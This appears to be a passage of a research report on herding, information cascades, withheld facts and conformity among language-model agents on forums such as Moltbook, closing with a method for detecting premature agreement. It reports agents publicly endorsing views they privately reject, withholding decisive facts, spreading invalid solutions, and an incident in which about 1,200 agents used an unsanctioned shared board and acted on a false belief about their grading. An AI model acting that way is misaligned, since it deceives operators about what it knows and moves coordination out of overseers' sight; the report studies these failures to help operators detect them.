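| Five reasoning models, mean | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Eight other models, mean | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

When Gemma 3 4B agents saw a ranked list, the first 30 almost entirely determined the outcome, and the songs' appeal to independent agents had little effect. The figures for the better models are harder to interpret because agents running on the same model have similar tastes, so the first 30 agents' choices would partly predict the rest even if no agent saw any counts. That may explain much of GPT-5's 0.82 under weak influence, where independent taste predicted the outcome better than the first 30 agents did.

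People's markets tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, choices in the second half of the world's history matched the independent ranking better than choices in the first half. Among the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The effect of an early accident therefore usually didn't fade over the course of 720 agents, although it might have in a longer run.

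Two checks suggest that the effect does not depend on one setting. Divergence was slightly higher when the eight ordinary models' output was less random. Letting agents open 12 songs instead of four cut mean divergence from 1.19 to 0.75, but unpredictability fell only from 0.0239 to 0.0201.

The comparison with people is much looser than the one among models. People listened to songs by real bands, chose how many to try and downloaded what they liked, while agents read lyrics, opened exactly four songs and made recommendations. People also favoured the top of a list far more than most models did, even when the order was random. Part of the human effect in the ranked market may therefore come from list position, and if so, the experiment understates how much more the models herd.

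It is also unclear how much of this herding is a mistake. There was no correct song to choose, and an agent recommending songs to others might sensibly consider their popularity. The agents exchanged no messages, so the experiment could not test whether a bad argument would spread or a good objection would stop the herding. All the agents in each population ran on the same model. The experiment is good evidence about vote counts and ranked feeds in agent forums, where hiding the counts is one obvious remedy to try, but weaker evidence about replies that contain reasons.

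### What changes as the group grows

Whether early accidents matter less in a bigger group depends on how the agents observe one another.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied groups in which agents meet only in pairs. In each meeting, both agents choose one of two words at the same time, gaining 100 points if the words match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and never sees the group as a whole. To simulate large groups with less compute, the researchers extracted each model's word probabilities for all 1,365 possible memories and had the simulated agents draw from those. They tested four models and eleven word pairs that tend to show social bias.

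When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time. That share rose to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100 and 100%, after rounding, for groups of 1,000. In a small group, a few chance matches at the start quickly fill every agent's memory. Chance averages out over the many simultaneous meetings in a large group, so a slight bias in how the model responds to its memories decides the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

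Groups sometimes settled on a different word from the one individual agents preferred. Llama 3.1 agents with no history preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", individual agents on all four models started with nearly the same preference, but groups on two of the models converged on one word and groups on the other two converged on the other. So testing one agent, or a group of five, can give the wrong idea of what a group of fifty will do.

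Agents in a thread, by contrast, post in sequence and may all read the same first replies. In a cascade, the first two verdicts constrain the thousandth agent as much as they constrain the third, because there are no separate starts to average out. In the song experiment, too, early leads persisted even with 720 agents. A bad start may even be harder to correct in a larger group. De Marzo and colleagues found that as the list of other agents grew, the models' own bias tended to weaken, but the majority's influence did not.

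Splitting one large thread into many small groups that start separately would bring a forum closer to the pairwise case, at least until the groups read one another's conclusions. But this would only remove the role of chance. If every agent runs on the same model, the groups could still all settle on the same wrong answer. Flint and colleagues tested only single-model groups in which any agent could meet any other, and no choice of word was right or wrong, so their experiment can't show how often this would happen.

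### Do more capable models herd less?

In the song experiment, more capable models tended to herd less. Hashemi and colleagues compared herding with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, general problem-solving and work as an agent. Scores ranged from 1 for Gemma 3 4B to 48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between score and herding was −0.85, where −1 would mean that every step up in score went with less herding. Under weak influence it was −0.55, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

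The sample has only thirteen models, and most of the high scorers are reasoning models, so the effects of general ability and written reasoning are hard to separate. Two models from the same company suggest that reasoning matters apart from general ability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, has a slightly lower score than DeepSeek-V3.1 (19 against 21), but under strong influence its choices matched its independent ones much better (0.63 against 0.32). But Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.67 without reasoning, while GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, reached only 0.39.

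De Marzo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about capability. They compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families. In all three, the larger model usually followed the majority more, but the difference was large in only one. They warn that the problem may grow as models improve.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. De Marzo and colleagues ran their models with reasoning switched off or at the lowest setting, so they could not have seen any benefit from it. The studies agree where they overlap, since in the song experiment Gemma 3 27B also strayed further from its independent choices than the smaller Gemma 3 12B. If other agents' opinions are nearly all the information in the prompt, a model that reads more carefully may well follow them more closely. If the model also has lyrics to judge, careful reading could make it follow them less. Most likely,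 written reasoning helps a model resist the majority when it has something else to reason about, and size alone does not help. Running one model on both tasks, with its reasoning on and off, would test this.

Earlier research on model size is mixed too. Perez and colleagues (2023) found that larger models agreed more with what a user had said, but Weng and colleagues (2025) found that they were more independent of their peers.

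The newest model in these experiments is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and developers have since released stronger ones. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, but they measured errors that the models shared without seeing one another's answers. A model could resist the crowd perfectly and still make those errors, so a low herding score may not be enough. It is also only a guess that the newest models herd less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest capability score of the thirteen models, yet under weak influence the choices of its first 30 agents predicted the later choices better (0.95) than its independent tastes matched the final shares (0.74).

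## Facts withheld and objections left unanswered

In a cascade, an agent whose own test contradicts the thread agrees anyway, and its result never appears. Threads can also lose evidence without a cascade. An agent may have a contrary fact and not post it, perhaps because nothing marks the fact as important. It may mention the fact once and drop it when the others move on, or post a clear objection that nobody answers. A later reader can easily mistake any of these for agreement.

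Suppose ten agents open a thread and each checks its claim with its own test, which is right 70% of the time. An agent posts only if its test contradicts the claim. If every contrary result is posted, ten silent agents are equivalent to ten agreeing tests and multiply the odds for the claim by about 4,800. If agents post only one contrary result in five, each stays silent with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94 when the claim is true and 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86 when it is false, so ten silences multiply the odds by only about 2.4. Agents that ran no test add no evidence by staying silent.

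### The hidden-profile task

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced what is now called the hidden-profile task, which measures this loss. Every member of a group receives the same facts, which favour a wrong option, and some members also receive facts that nobody else has. All the facts together favour the right option. No member knows in advance which facts the others lack.

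*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose between three places of safety. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a massive fire is blocking the truck. The right choice is North Hill, which still has a driveway. None of the private facts looks decisive alone, so an agent that posts only what seems important may well leave its fact out.

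On three tasks of this kind, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. For GPT-4.1 agents, the figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks, and tested 15 models on it. After discussion, agents were right 30.1% of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups.

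Anthropic ran a version with groups of four Claude agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, for 400 episodes per model. A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running on Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% of the time in groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents voted at random, the better option would get at least three votes in 31% of episodes, so for most of these models discussion helped little or not at all.

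The agents erred mostly because they didn't share facts, not because they misunderstood them. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything in the first round, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Merely telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy to only 46.7% on the three original tasks. A short procedure raised it to 80%, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed. In each of two rounds, every agent posted one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then it summarised the evidence and voted.

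Discussion seemed to help larger groups less. It improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But the larger group sizes were each tested on only five tasks, and groups of six improved more than groups of five, so the trend is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much a better model helps. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups of that model performed, while Anthropic found that performance rose with model intelligence. Anthropic compared models within one family, including a much newer one. Its result suggests that a strong enough model can largely overcome the problem, but the evidence is mainly the jump in performance at Mythos 5.

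These percentages come from tasks built to mislead, so they don't estimate how often real threads go wrong. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if agents without the full facts were right at most 20% of the time. Converging on the shared facts does no harm when those facts point to the truth.

A group may give too little weight to a fact even after hearing it. Human groups tend to give more weight to information that more members have. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) reports a similar effect when a language model decides from a record of the discussion. Labels showing which agents had each fact affected how much weight the model gave it, separately from the effect of the order in which the facts were listed. A test that one agent ran may therefore count for less than a weaker observation that nine agents have repeated.

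### Dissent that stays private

Agents may also withhold an entire opinion. In 1974, the German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the "spiral of silence," in which people who think their view is unpopular keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the view look rarer than it is, which leads more people who hold it to keep quiet.

Language models can produce something similar without any fear of isolation. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2025), 100 agents rated a film from 1 to 10, one after another. Some agents had a persona, with an occupation and interests, and some saw the average of the earlier ratings. With personas alone, ratings stayed varied and showed no trend. With the average alone, the early ratings fixed the outcome almost at once. The agents started out divided and the majority grew steadily only when they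 had both a persona and the average.

Every agent had to give a rating, so none could stay silent. The experiment didn't also collect private ratings, so it can't show whether an agent concealed its view or changed it. It also used GPT-4o mini and small open models, which are now old.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) compares agents' private views with their public statements. Each discussion had 20 agents, and the prompt gave 16 of them reasons to oppose a policy, such as a full-time return to the office. Those 16 confirmed their opposition in private before the discussion began. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, 64% to 94% of these opponents then made public statements that were neutral or supportive. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group reject a norm but each acts as if it were alone.

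The prompt told the opponents that they wanted to fit in, so much of this result is unsurprising. But the rate was still 52% to 92% after YS removed that line and the description of a consensus. The scoring program was crude because it looked for words such as "oppose" and "concerns", but a comparison with human judgements suggested that, if anything, it understated conformity.

YS then inserted a message from one open dissenter, who voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. Public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models (6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6) and in 48% for GPT-4o. The dissenter gave no reasons, so an objection that comes with a test log might have more effect.

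### When a right minority can recover

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, offer a mathematical model of when such withholding locks a group into a wrong answer. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, either of which may be right or wrong, and it sees the public answers of at least three others. If most of those contradict its private answer, one of two things happens:

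- With probability c, the agent withholds its answer and states the majority's. It then adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a, which the model calls internalisation.
- Otherwise it states its own answer. It then reconsiders with probability ρ times the share of visible answers that disagree with it, and ends up right with probability r.

An agent that agrees with the majority states its answer and may also reconsider if it sees dissent.

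Now suppose nearly everyone is wrong. In each round, the few agents that are right lose a fraction ca of their number to internalisation. Those that speak up prompt others to reconsider and gain (1 − c)ρr, but some of them also reconsider and switch to the wrong answer, which costs (1 − c)ρ(1 − r). The net gain from speaking up is (1 − c)γ, where γ = ρ(2r − 1). The right minority grows if this gain exceeds ca, which happens when c is below a critical rate:

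c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, γ is 0.6 and c* is about 0.55. Even a tiny minority with the right answer will then win if its members speak up more than 45% of the time. If agents never come to believe what they say, c* is 1, so withholding alone cannot lock the group into a wrong answer. If reconsidering leads to the right answer no more than half the time, the group cannot recover, however often agents speak up.

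Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine language models in teams of five, acting as a hiring panel. The better candidate was the one with more positive findings. A shared briefing listed three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents' private notes added one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so these agents saw a four-to-three lead for the weaker. An "informed" agent's notes added one for the weaker and four for the stronger, so it saw a five-to-four lead for the stronger. Each team had between zero and three informed agents. Each agent first answered independently. In each of the three rounds that followed, it stated a recommendation, could share one finding, and gave its private answer in response to a separate query.

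Agents withheld more when prompted to value cohesion and less when prompted to be honest. Discussion improved on the initial vote by a smaller amount when a team's estimated withholding rate was further above its own c*. The pattern also appeared on HiddenBench and a medical benchmark, but was unclear on a set of multi-step questions.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers replaced the public answers of four models. Substituting the visible majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Substituting the agent's private answer raised the gain for GPT-4o mini but made little difference for the other three, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, because their public and private answers already matched.

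With newer models, hidden disagreement may therefore be a smaller problem than withheld facts. The reasoning models mostly shared findings that supported their own answer. Their teams used the evidence well when they had enough of it, but often no agent shared the decisive findings. GPT-4o mini teams collected more of the evidence but used it less well.

Switching reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, increased the gain from discussion in all six models where the researchers tried it. This seems to conflict with the song experiment, where reasoning models followed the crowd less. One possible explanation is that every agent in the song experiment could read the lyrics of the songs it chose, while here the visible findings favour the wrong candidate until someone shares the rest. An agent that counts the visible findings carefully will join the wrong majority believing it is right. Mansuri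 and colleagues' breakdown fits this explanation, because in most of the rounds that they counted as withholding by reasoning models, both the visible evidence and the agent's private answer supported the majority.

So "withholding" in this study includes some ordinary persuasion. The private answer is also only what a model writes when the prompt promises privacy, and Mansuri and colleagues don't claim that it reveals a belief. Their model of the teams also underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong start, which matters for forums. It tracks answers but not facts, and the teams recovered when hidden findings reached the shared evidence.

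### Challenge and repair on Moltbook

On a public forum, an objection can also fail because the poster it addresses never comes back. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with five Reddit communities on similar subjects. The Reddit comments were from 2018 to 2021, before language models could have written many of them. A program searched for challenges (replies that contest an earlier message) using phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong".

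| Average over five communities | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that draw any reply | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returns | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges that lead to an exchange of several turns | 38.5% | 0.09% |

Zhang and colleagues also counted complete corrections, meaning exchanges of at least two comments in which the challenged author returned and clarified, conceded or added evidence. Using GPT-5.4 as the judge, they found complete corrections after 34.4% of 500 sampled challenges on Reddit and 0.4% (4) of 1,005 on Moltbook.

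The program was less accurate on Moltbook, where GPT-5.4 confirmed only 22% of the challenges the program flagged, compared with 66% on Reddit. The paper's example of a typical unanswered challenge on Moltbook contains the cue word "stop", in advice to stop compressing values into rules, but it reads more like an elaboration than an objection. Correcting for these errors as generously as possible raises the share of answered challenges to 8.4% on Moltbook and 89.2% on Reddit. The Reddit share is then still about 11 times the Moltbook share, down from about 33 times.

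The Moltbook data end on 17 February 2026, about two weeks before Moltbook redesigned its site and told agents to deal with activity on their own posts first. Later threads may therefore contain more replies to challenges.

Agents could often repair a claim when they returned to it. In a stricter sample of 100 challenges, only nine had any continuation, but GPT-5.4 judged that five of these contained a substantive repair. A separate experiment suggests that agents' responses depend on whether they can see the challenge. Zhang and colleagues gave models a claim to defend and varied whether the context included the text of a challenge. GPT-5.4 used phrases of concession or clarification, such as "fair point", 40.9% of the time when it saw the challenge and 7.8% when it did not. A friendly comment of the same length had no such effect (7.3%). Notifying the agent that someone had replied had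 less effect than showing it the text.

Concessions can be mere politeness, and an author who concedes may have been right in the first place. If an agent posts a claim and its software never fetches the thread again, the model never sees later objections, so its silence doesn't show whether it could answer them.

### What would make the twelfth agent's test count

In the thread about the software library, the twelfth agent did post its contrary result, but the result can change an agent's stance only if some of the other eleven read the thread again. If none does, ρ is zero in Mansuri and colleagues' formula, and so are γ and c*, so posting the result cannot help. New arrivals would see the twelfth agent's reply alongside eleven replies on the other side.

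The thread also contains a small hidden profile. Each of the two agents that saw corrupted dates can find out which machine image it used, but has no particular reason to mention it. Until both do, a reader sees two tests against one and doesn't know that the two used the same image, which would make them look more like a single check. The twelfth agent would therefore do better to describe its own system and ask the two testers about theirs than to repeat that the library works. Asking in direct replies would help if the forum's software loads such replies on an agent's next visit.

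How much has to change then depends on who decides and how. If the operator counts votes, six of the eleven agents would have to return and reverse their stance for a seven-to-five majority, and most of them have no test of their own to reconsider. If the operator counts the checks agents have run, two short answers about the image are enough to reopen the question, though not to prove the twelfth agent right. To prove that, one of the testers would still have to run the old version of the library on the shared image.

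## Pile-ons in forums where agents post

The twelfth agent's test would be much harder to find among two hundred replies than among eleven. Agents can bury a useful result this way without disputing it or even reading it. People usually call this a "pile-on", but they use the term for at least four different problems, only one of which is well documented on agent forums.

### Four kinds of pile-on

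Suppose the thread about the software library is one of twelve bug reports on a working forum. Any of these might happen:

- Crowding of attention: sixty agents reply to the library report, and nobody opens the other eleven.
- Repetition of one opinion: most of the sixty write "confirmed" and cite earlier replies.
- Duplicated work: thirty agents each run the same test on copies of the same machine image.
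- Hostility: twenty agents turn on the twelfth agent for disagreeing.

Each can occur without the others. Duplicated work is useful when it provides an independent check and wasteful otherwise, especially if it leaves other reports unread. Reports can go unread even when agents don't imitate one another. If twelve agents each pick one of the twelve reports at random, about four reports will go unread.

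Researchers have measured crowding better than any other kind of pile-on, using Moltbook. The evidence on duplicated work is limited mostly to observations, such as 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents creating a branch with the same name.

The evidence on repetition is indirect. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human debates and social media to label how each Moltbook comment related to the message it answered. About 34% supported that message, 1.3% rephrased it, 0.01% conflicted with it and 64.6% had no argumentative connection to it. The near absence of conflict is weak evidence of one-sided agreement, because the classifier probably missed most disagreement. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label Moltbook comments and found open antagonism towards another agent in 3.6% of those under non-antagonistic posts. Disagreement should be more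 common than antagonism. Zerhoudi and colleagues' classifier also wasn't built to detect whether many comments took the same stance on one claim.

Hostility seems to come more from a few accounts that attack widely than from crowds attacking one target. Feng and colleagues found much less antagonism in agents' comments than in Reddit comments. Most antagonistic comments got no reply, and the replies they did get were mostly neutral. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 3.1% of about 2.5 million posts and comments as toxic, meaning harassment, insults or hate speech. Ten accounts wrote a fifth of all the posts and comments labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious.

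Posts by accounts with negative karma may be an exception. They averaged 63 comments, compared with about five for all posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe these accounts as provocative, but the comments may have been automated chatter rather than attacks.

### Forty days of Moltbook threads

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.31 million posts and 6.7 million comments from more than 120,000 agents, covering 27 January to 9 March 2026. Their main measurements of threads were these:

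| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Posts with at least one comment | 40.4% |
| Median time to the first comment | 55 seconds |
| First comments that arrived within five minutes | 80.6% |
| Commented threads in which no comment got a reply | 85.6% |
| Commented threads in which the post's author never commented | 91.4% |
| Median number of different commenters in a commented thread | 2 |
| Commented threads in which one agent other than the author wrote over half the comments | 39.5% |

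Most Moltbook posts got no comments, and most of the rest drew a couple of agents that replied to the post and left, so the typical thread does not resemble a pile-on. The crowding is in a small number of threads. In the most extreme case, a post's page displayed a count of 99,463 comments, of which the researchers retrieved 25,786.

A thread is called flat when none of its comments has a reply. Flatness limits visible conversation, but it is a weaker measure of influence, because an agent can read every earlier comment and still reply directly to the post. The share of flat threads may also be somewhat too high, because Moltbook's interface returned only part of the deeper discussion and the researchers later retrieved complete copies of only 7,243 busy threads.

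The figure for threads dominated by one agent is less dramatic than it sounds, because it includes threads with only three comments, two of them from the same agent. By a stricter count, a single agent other than the author posted five or more comments in 58,747 threads, or about 11% of commented threads. Authors posted that many in only 4,954 of their own threads. In these threads, a high comment count reflects one busy account, so it is a very poor measure of how many agents cared.

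Zerhoudi and colleagues also report an advantage for the first comment, which received the largest share of replies 17.5% of the time. They consider this inconsistent with agents choosing comments by content. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many comments each thread had. In a thread with four comments, the first would get the most replies 25% of the time by chance, and 17.5% is above chance only when there are six or more. The first comment also has the longest time to collect replies. The song experiment is much better evidence that early leads matter.

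### Why agents crowd into a thread

The heartbeat schedule doesn't fit such fast comments. If two agents are willing to comment on a post, and each wakes once every 30 minutes at a random moment, the median wait for the first comment is almost nine minutes. A median of 55 seconds would require about 22 willing agents, and the thread would then have 22 commenters within half an hour rather than two. Until 5 February, Moltbook asked agents to visit only every four hours, yet the median wait for the first comment was 36 seconds, compared with 51 in the week after the change.

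Most first comments probably come from accounts that watch the site continuously, as Zerhoudi and colleagues suspect. A language model can read a post and write a short answer within seconds, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, so they are wrong to argue that these comments arrive too quickly for the accounts to have read the post. The speed is evidence of automation, but it doesn't indicate whether a comment is any good.

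The heartbeat may explain repeated comments better than it explains fast ones. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, researchers at Zenity Labs found that the heartbeat makes each agent read and comment on the same posts again every 30 minutes. An agent whose software saves no notes may have no record that it has already commented.

Waking at the same time matters most when an operator starts many agents together, because they all read the same version of the board. If they also run on the same model, they are likely to choose the same thread and write nearly the same reply.

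Agents can duplicate one another even when they start at different times, because they see only the replies that have already been posted. If ten agents a minute open a thread and each takes 30 seconds to write, about five unseen replies are in progress at any moment. When one agent points out that the library uses the wrong time zone, five others may be about to post the same thing, even if all of them are trying to avoid repetition. The problem is worst where agents do the most work before they post. If each agent first runs a ten-minute test, about a hundred replies are in progress at once.

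Ranking by activity can turn a small lead in attention into a large one. A post with a few early votes moves up the feed, more agents open it, and some of them vote or comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that this loop explains why posts with more comments also had more upvotes. The correlation was 0.317, so one count accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other. Well-known authors could produce the same pattern without any loop. An author's karma was the strongest predictor of whether a post got any response, and posts by accounts with more than 1,000 karma averaged 132 comments. Votes can't explain every large thread either, because the post with at least 25,786 comments had two upvotes.

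The share of posts that got a response also varied with length, from 16.6% for posts of ten words or fewer to 84.8% for posts of 500 words or more. Agents evidently didn't comment on whatever was at the top of the feed regardless of its content.

Notifications can keep a thread growing after new agents have stopped arriving. If a forum alerts the ten other participants to every reply, and each of them answers one alert in eight, each reply leads to 1.25 more on average and the thread tends to grow until something stops it. If they answer one alert in twenty, each reply leads to only 0.5 more and the discussion soon dies out. Moltbook was far from runaway growth. Its redesign around 1 March made activity on an agent's own posts the first priority, but authors took part in 12.7% of threads over the next four days, compared with 13.1% before.

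Finally, agents comment because their instructions encourage it. Moltbook's files included the phrases "communities need participation to thrive" and "be the friend who shows up". An agent with nothing to add can follow those instructions only by commenting anyway.

The same redesign told agents not to post merely because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%, from about 33,900 just before the redesign to 17,600 after it. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall directly to that instruction. It may well have helped, but the redesign changed several instructions at once. Part of the drop could also be the end of a surge, since agents had published only about 12,200 posts a day in the week before 25 February.

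### Do Moltbook agents respond to one another?

Crowding could gradually make agents more alike if they learn which contributions attract votes. Two studies of Moltbook's first weeks seem to disagree about whether agents learn this.

Feng and colleagues combined ten public datasets into a record of 148,335 agents up to 28 February, and concluded that agents respond strongly to rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell steadily to about 35% for agents with a karma of 5. Below that, the data were too erratic to interpret.

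Much of this pattern could arise by chance. If an agent's best post falls at a random place among its n posts, the expected share of posts after it is (n − 1)/(2n), which is a third for an agent with three posts and approaches half for an agent with many. So only the excess above 50% among high-karma agents needs another explanation. Rewards could explain it, but so could a decline in responses. In the week after 5 February, the share of Moltbook posts that drew any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. An agent that stayed active all month would tend to have received its highest score early, when more of the audience was responding, so more of its posts would come after its best one.

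Feng and colleagues also compared each agent's posts with its self-description. They used embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Across 9,214 agents, the average similarity fell from 0.345 before an agent's most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, and it fell for 71% of the agents. But the same study found that similarity falls over an agent's first seven days anyway. Without a comparison that splits each agent's history at a random post, it's unclear how much of the change is related to the votes.

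Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, made comparisons of this kind and found almost no response. The researchers, from the University of Maryland and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, used about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments. Their test of feedback worked like this:

1. Take ten consecutive posts by one agent and find the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest.
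2. Use embeddings to measure how far the ten posts as a whole are from each of those two sets.
3. Measure the same distances for the agent's next ten posts.
4. Add the movement towards the high scorers to the movement away from the low scorers. A positive total means that the agent shifted towards what others had rewarded.
5. Shuffle the scores among the first ten posts and repeat, to see what total chance would produce.

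The real totals centred on zero and nearly matched the shuffled ones. A second test covered the twenty posts an agent made before commenting on someone else's post and the twenty it made after. The agent's posts moved no closer to the one it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence".

No lasting leaders emerged either. The researchers ranked accounts each day by how many comments they drew, giving more weight to comments from accounts that drew many themselves, and the top accounts kept changing. They also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. The Decoder reports that 15 of these drew comments, and that only five of the 15 drew a reference to a user or post, which was usually invalid.

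The Maryland study has the better controls, and its findings cast doubt on the claim that rewards steer what agents write. But they don't show that agents would ignore votes they could see. More than half of Moltbook's posts had no upvotes, so the three "best" and three "worst" posts in a group of ten may often have been nearly tied. Until the March redesign, the checklist that agents followed on each visit didn't include looking at responses to their own posts, so many agents may never have learned their scores.

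The tests also only covered agents with at least twenty or forty posts, while the average agent in Feng and colleagues' data wrote seven. The most frequent posters are the most likely to be running a fixed script. So the finding of no influence applies mainly to the busiest accounts, and might not hold for an agent that visits twice a day and reads carefully.

The two studies are also compatible to some extent. An agent can drift away from its self-description without drifting towards whatever earned it votes.

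### Crowding without influence

Agents can crowd into a thread without influencing one another. For example, two hundred agents might each open the top post in the feed, skip the comments and write "Great insight". The feed's ranking and the agents' instructions would have produced the crowd, and each agent would have written the same words in an empty thread. The comments would still not be independent checks on the post, because none of the agents tested anything.

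Moltbook came close to this on 9 February, when 96% of the day's posts, or 356,389, were commands in a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, according to Feng and colleagues. These posts followed one machine-readable format, and the agents posting them shared an incentive to publish them, so nobody needed to persuade anyone in a thread. But some agents noticed what was happening. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the scheme in ordinary language outside the communities devoted to such tokens, and 305 of these were complaints, for example that spam had replaced conversation.

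Other agents might influence which thread an agent opens, what it writes there, and what it later writes elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested only the last of these effects. Most agents would probably not show it, because the thread an agent commented on may no longer be in its context when it writes its next post.

The herding experiments tested the other two effects. Their agents could see the others' choices while making their own, and often followed them strongly. This is consistent with the Maryland result, because a model can closely follow text in its context and be unaffected once that text is gone.

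A group can also get stuck even if no agent remembers the discussion afterward, as happened in De Marzo and colleagues' simulations. A thread preserves earlier posts, so a late arrival can be influenced by agents that have forgotten the discussion.

Data from Moltbook threads hint at pile-ons. Feng and colleagues found that when a post was antagonistic, the share of antagonistic comments under it rose from 3.6% to 13.7%. When an early comment was antagonistic, the share of antagonistic replies to it rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. They interpret this as contagion, but a contentious subject could provoke the same reaction from agents that never read one another's comments. The comparison doesn't control for subject, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

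The experiments also give reason to expect fairly little conformity on Moltbook. Agents in the experiments had to choose among fixed options while seeing other agents' choices. Nearly two thirds of Moltbook comments have no argumentative relation to what they reply to, so there is often no stated position to conform to. Agents deciding whether a bug is real are in a situation much closer to the experiments, so the finding that Moltbook agents ignore one another shouldn't reassure their operator.

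### Boards for shared work

Agents on working forums adopt one another's results. Clark summarised a Google DeepMind experiment in the newsletter *Import AI 472*. In the experiment, invalid solutions to mathematics problems spread among 100 agents within half an hour, mainly through a shared library of accepted answers. About a quarter of the agents objected, some of them on the public board, but they had no way to dispute or remove a submission.

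So the bad solutions and the objections to them spread partly through different channels. An agent that takes answers from a library and doesn't open the board can build on a result without learning that anyone has challenged it. Its silence on the board isn't evidence that it agrees. Counting the stances in the thread would miss such agents, even though they may do the most to spread the claim.

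An assumption that nobody thinks to challenge can also spread through a board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared an unsanctioned board and acted on a common belief about their grading. METR understands that belief to have been false.

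An assumption of that kind is hard to find by looking for agreement. Suppose every agent on the software library's forum assumed, without testing it, that the shared machine image was sound. They could argue for days about which line of code corrupts the dates, and their stances might stay evenly split. But none of them would post that the image was sound, so their consensus about it would not be visible.

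## Detecting premature agreement from the record of a thread

An operator deciding how far to trust a consensus often has only the stored text, author and time of each reply. That is enough to find many threads in which agreement goes beyond what the evidence supports, though not to prove that a claim is false. The operator can compare the number of agents who agree with the number of separate pieces of evidence from outside the thread that their agreement rests on.

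### Tracing replies to their sources

1. Split the thread into claims. "The new version corrupts dates" and "going back to the old version fixes it" need separate tallies, because an agent may have tested only one of them.
2. For each claim, label every reply's stance, whether the reply reports a test that its author ran, and what it relies on. That could be a test, a document, an earlier reply or nothing stated.
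3. Trace each reply back. If the ninth reply cites the fifth and the fifth cites the opening post, the ninth rests on the opening post. Stop at anything that came from outside the thread, such as a test or a document, and count it as a source. An untested assertion is not a source, and two tests on the same machine image count as one.
4. After each new reply, take every agent's latest stance and recompute the share that agree, the stance entropy and the number of distinct sources.
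5. Flag the thread if agreement keeps growing while the number of sources stays the same.

Stance entropy measures how evenly the agents are spread over the stances. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents holding each stance. It is 0 if all agents hold the same stance, 1 bit if they split evenly between two, and 1.58 bits if they split evenly among three.

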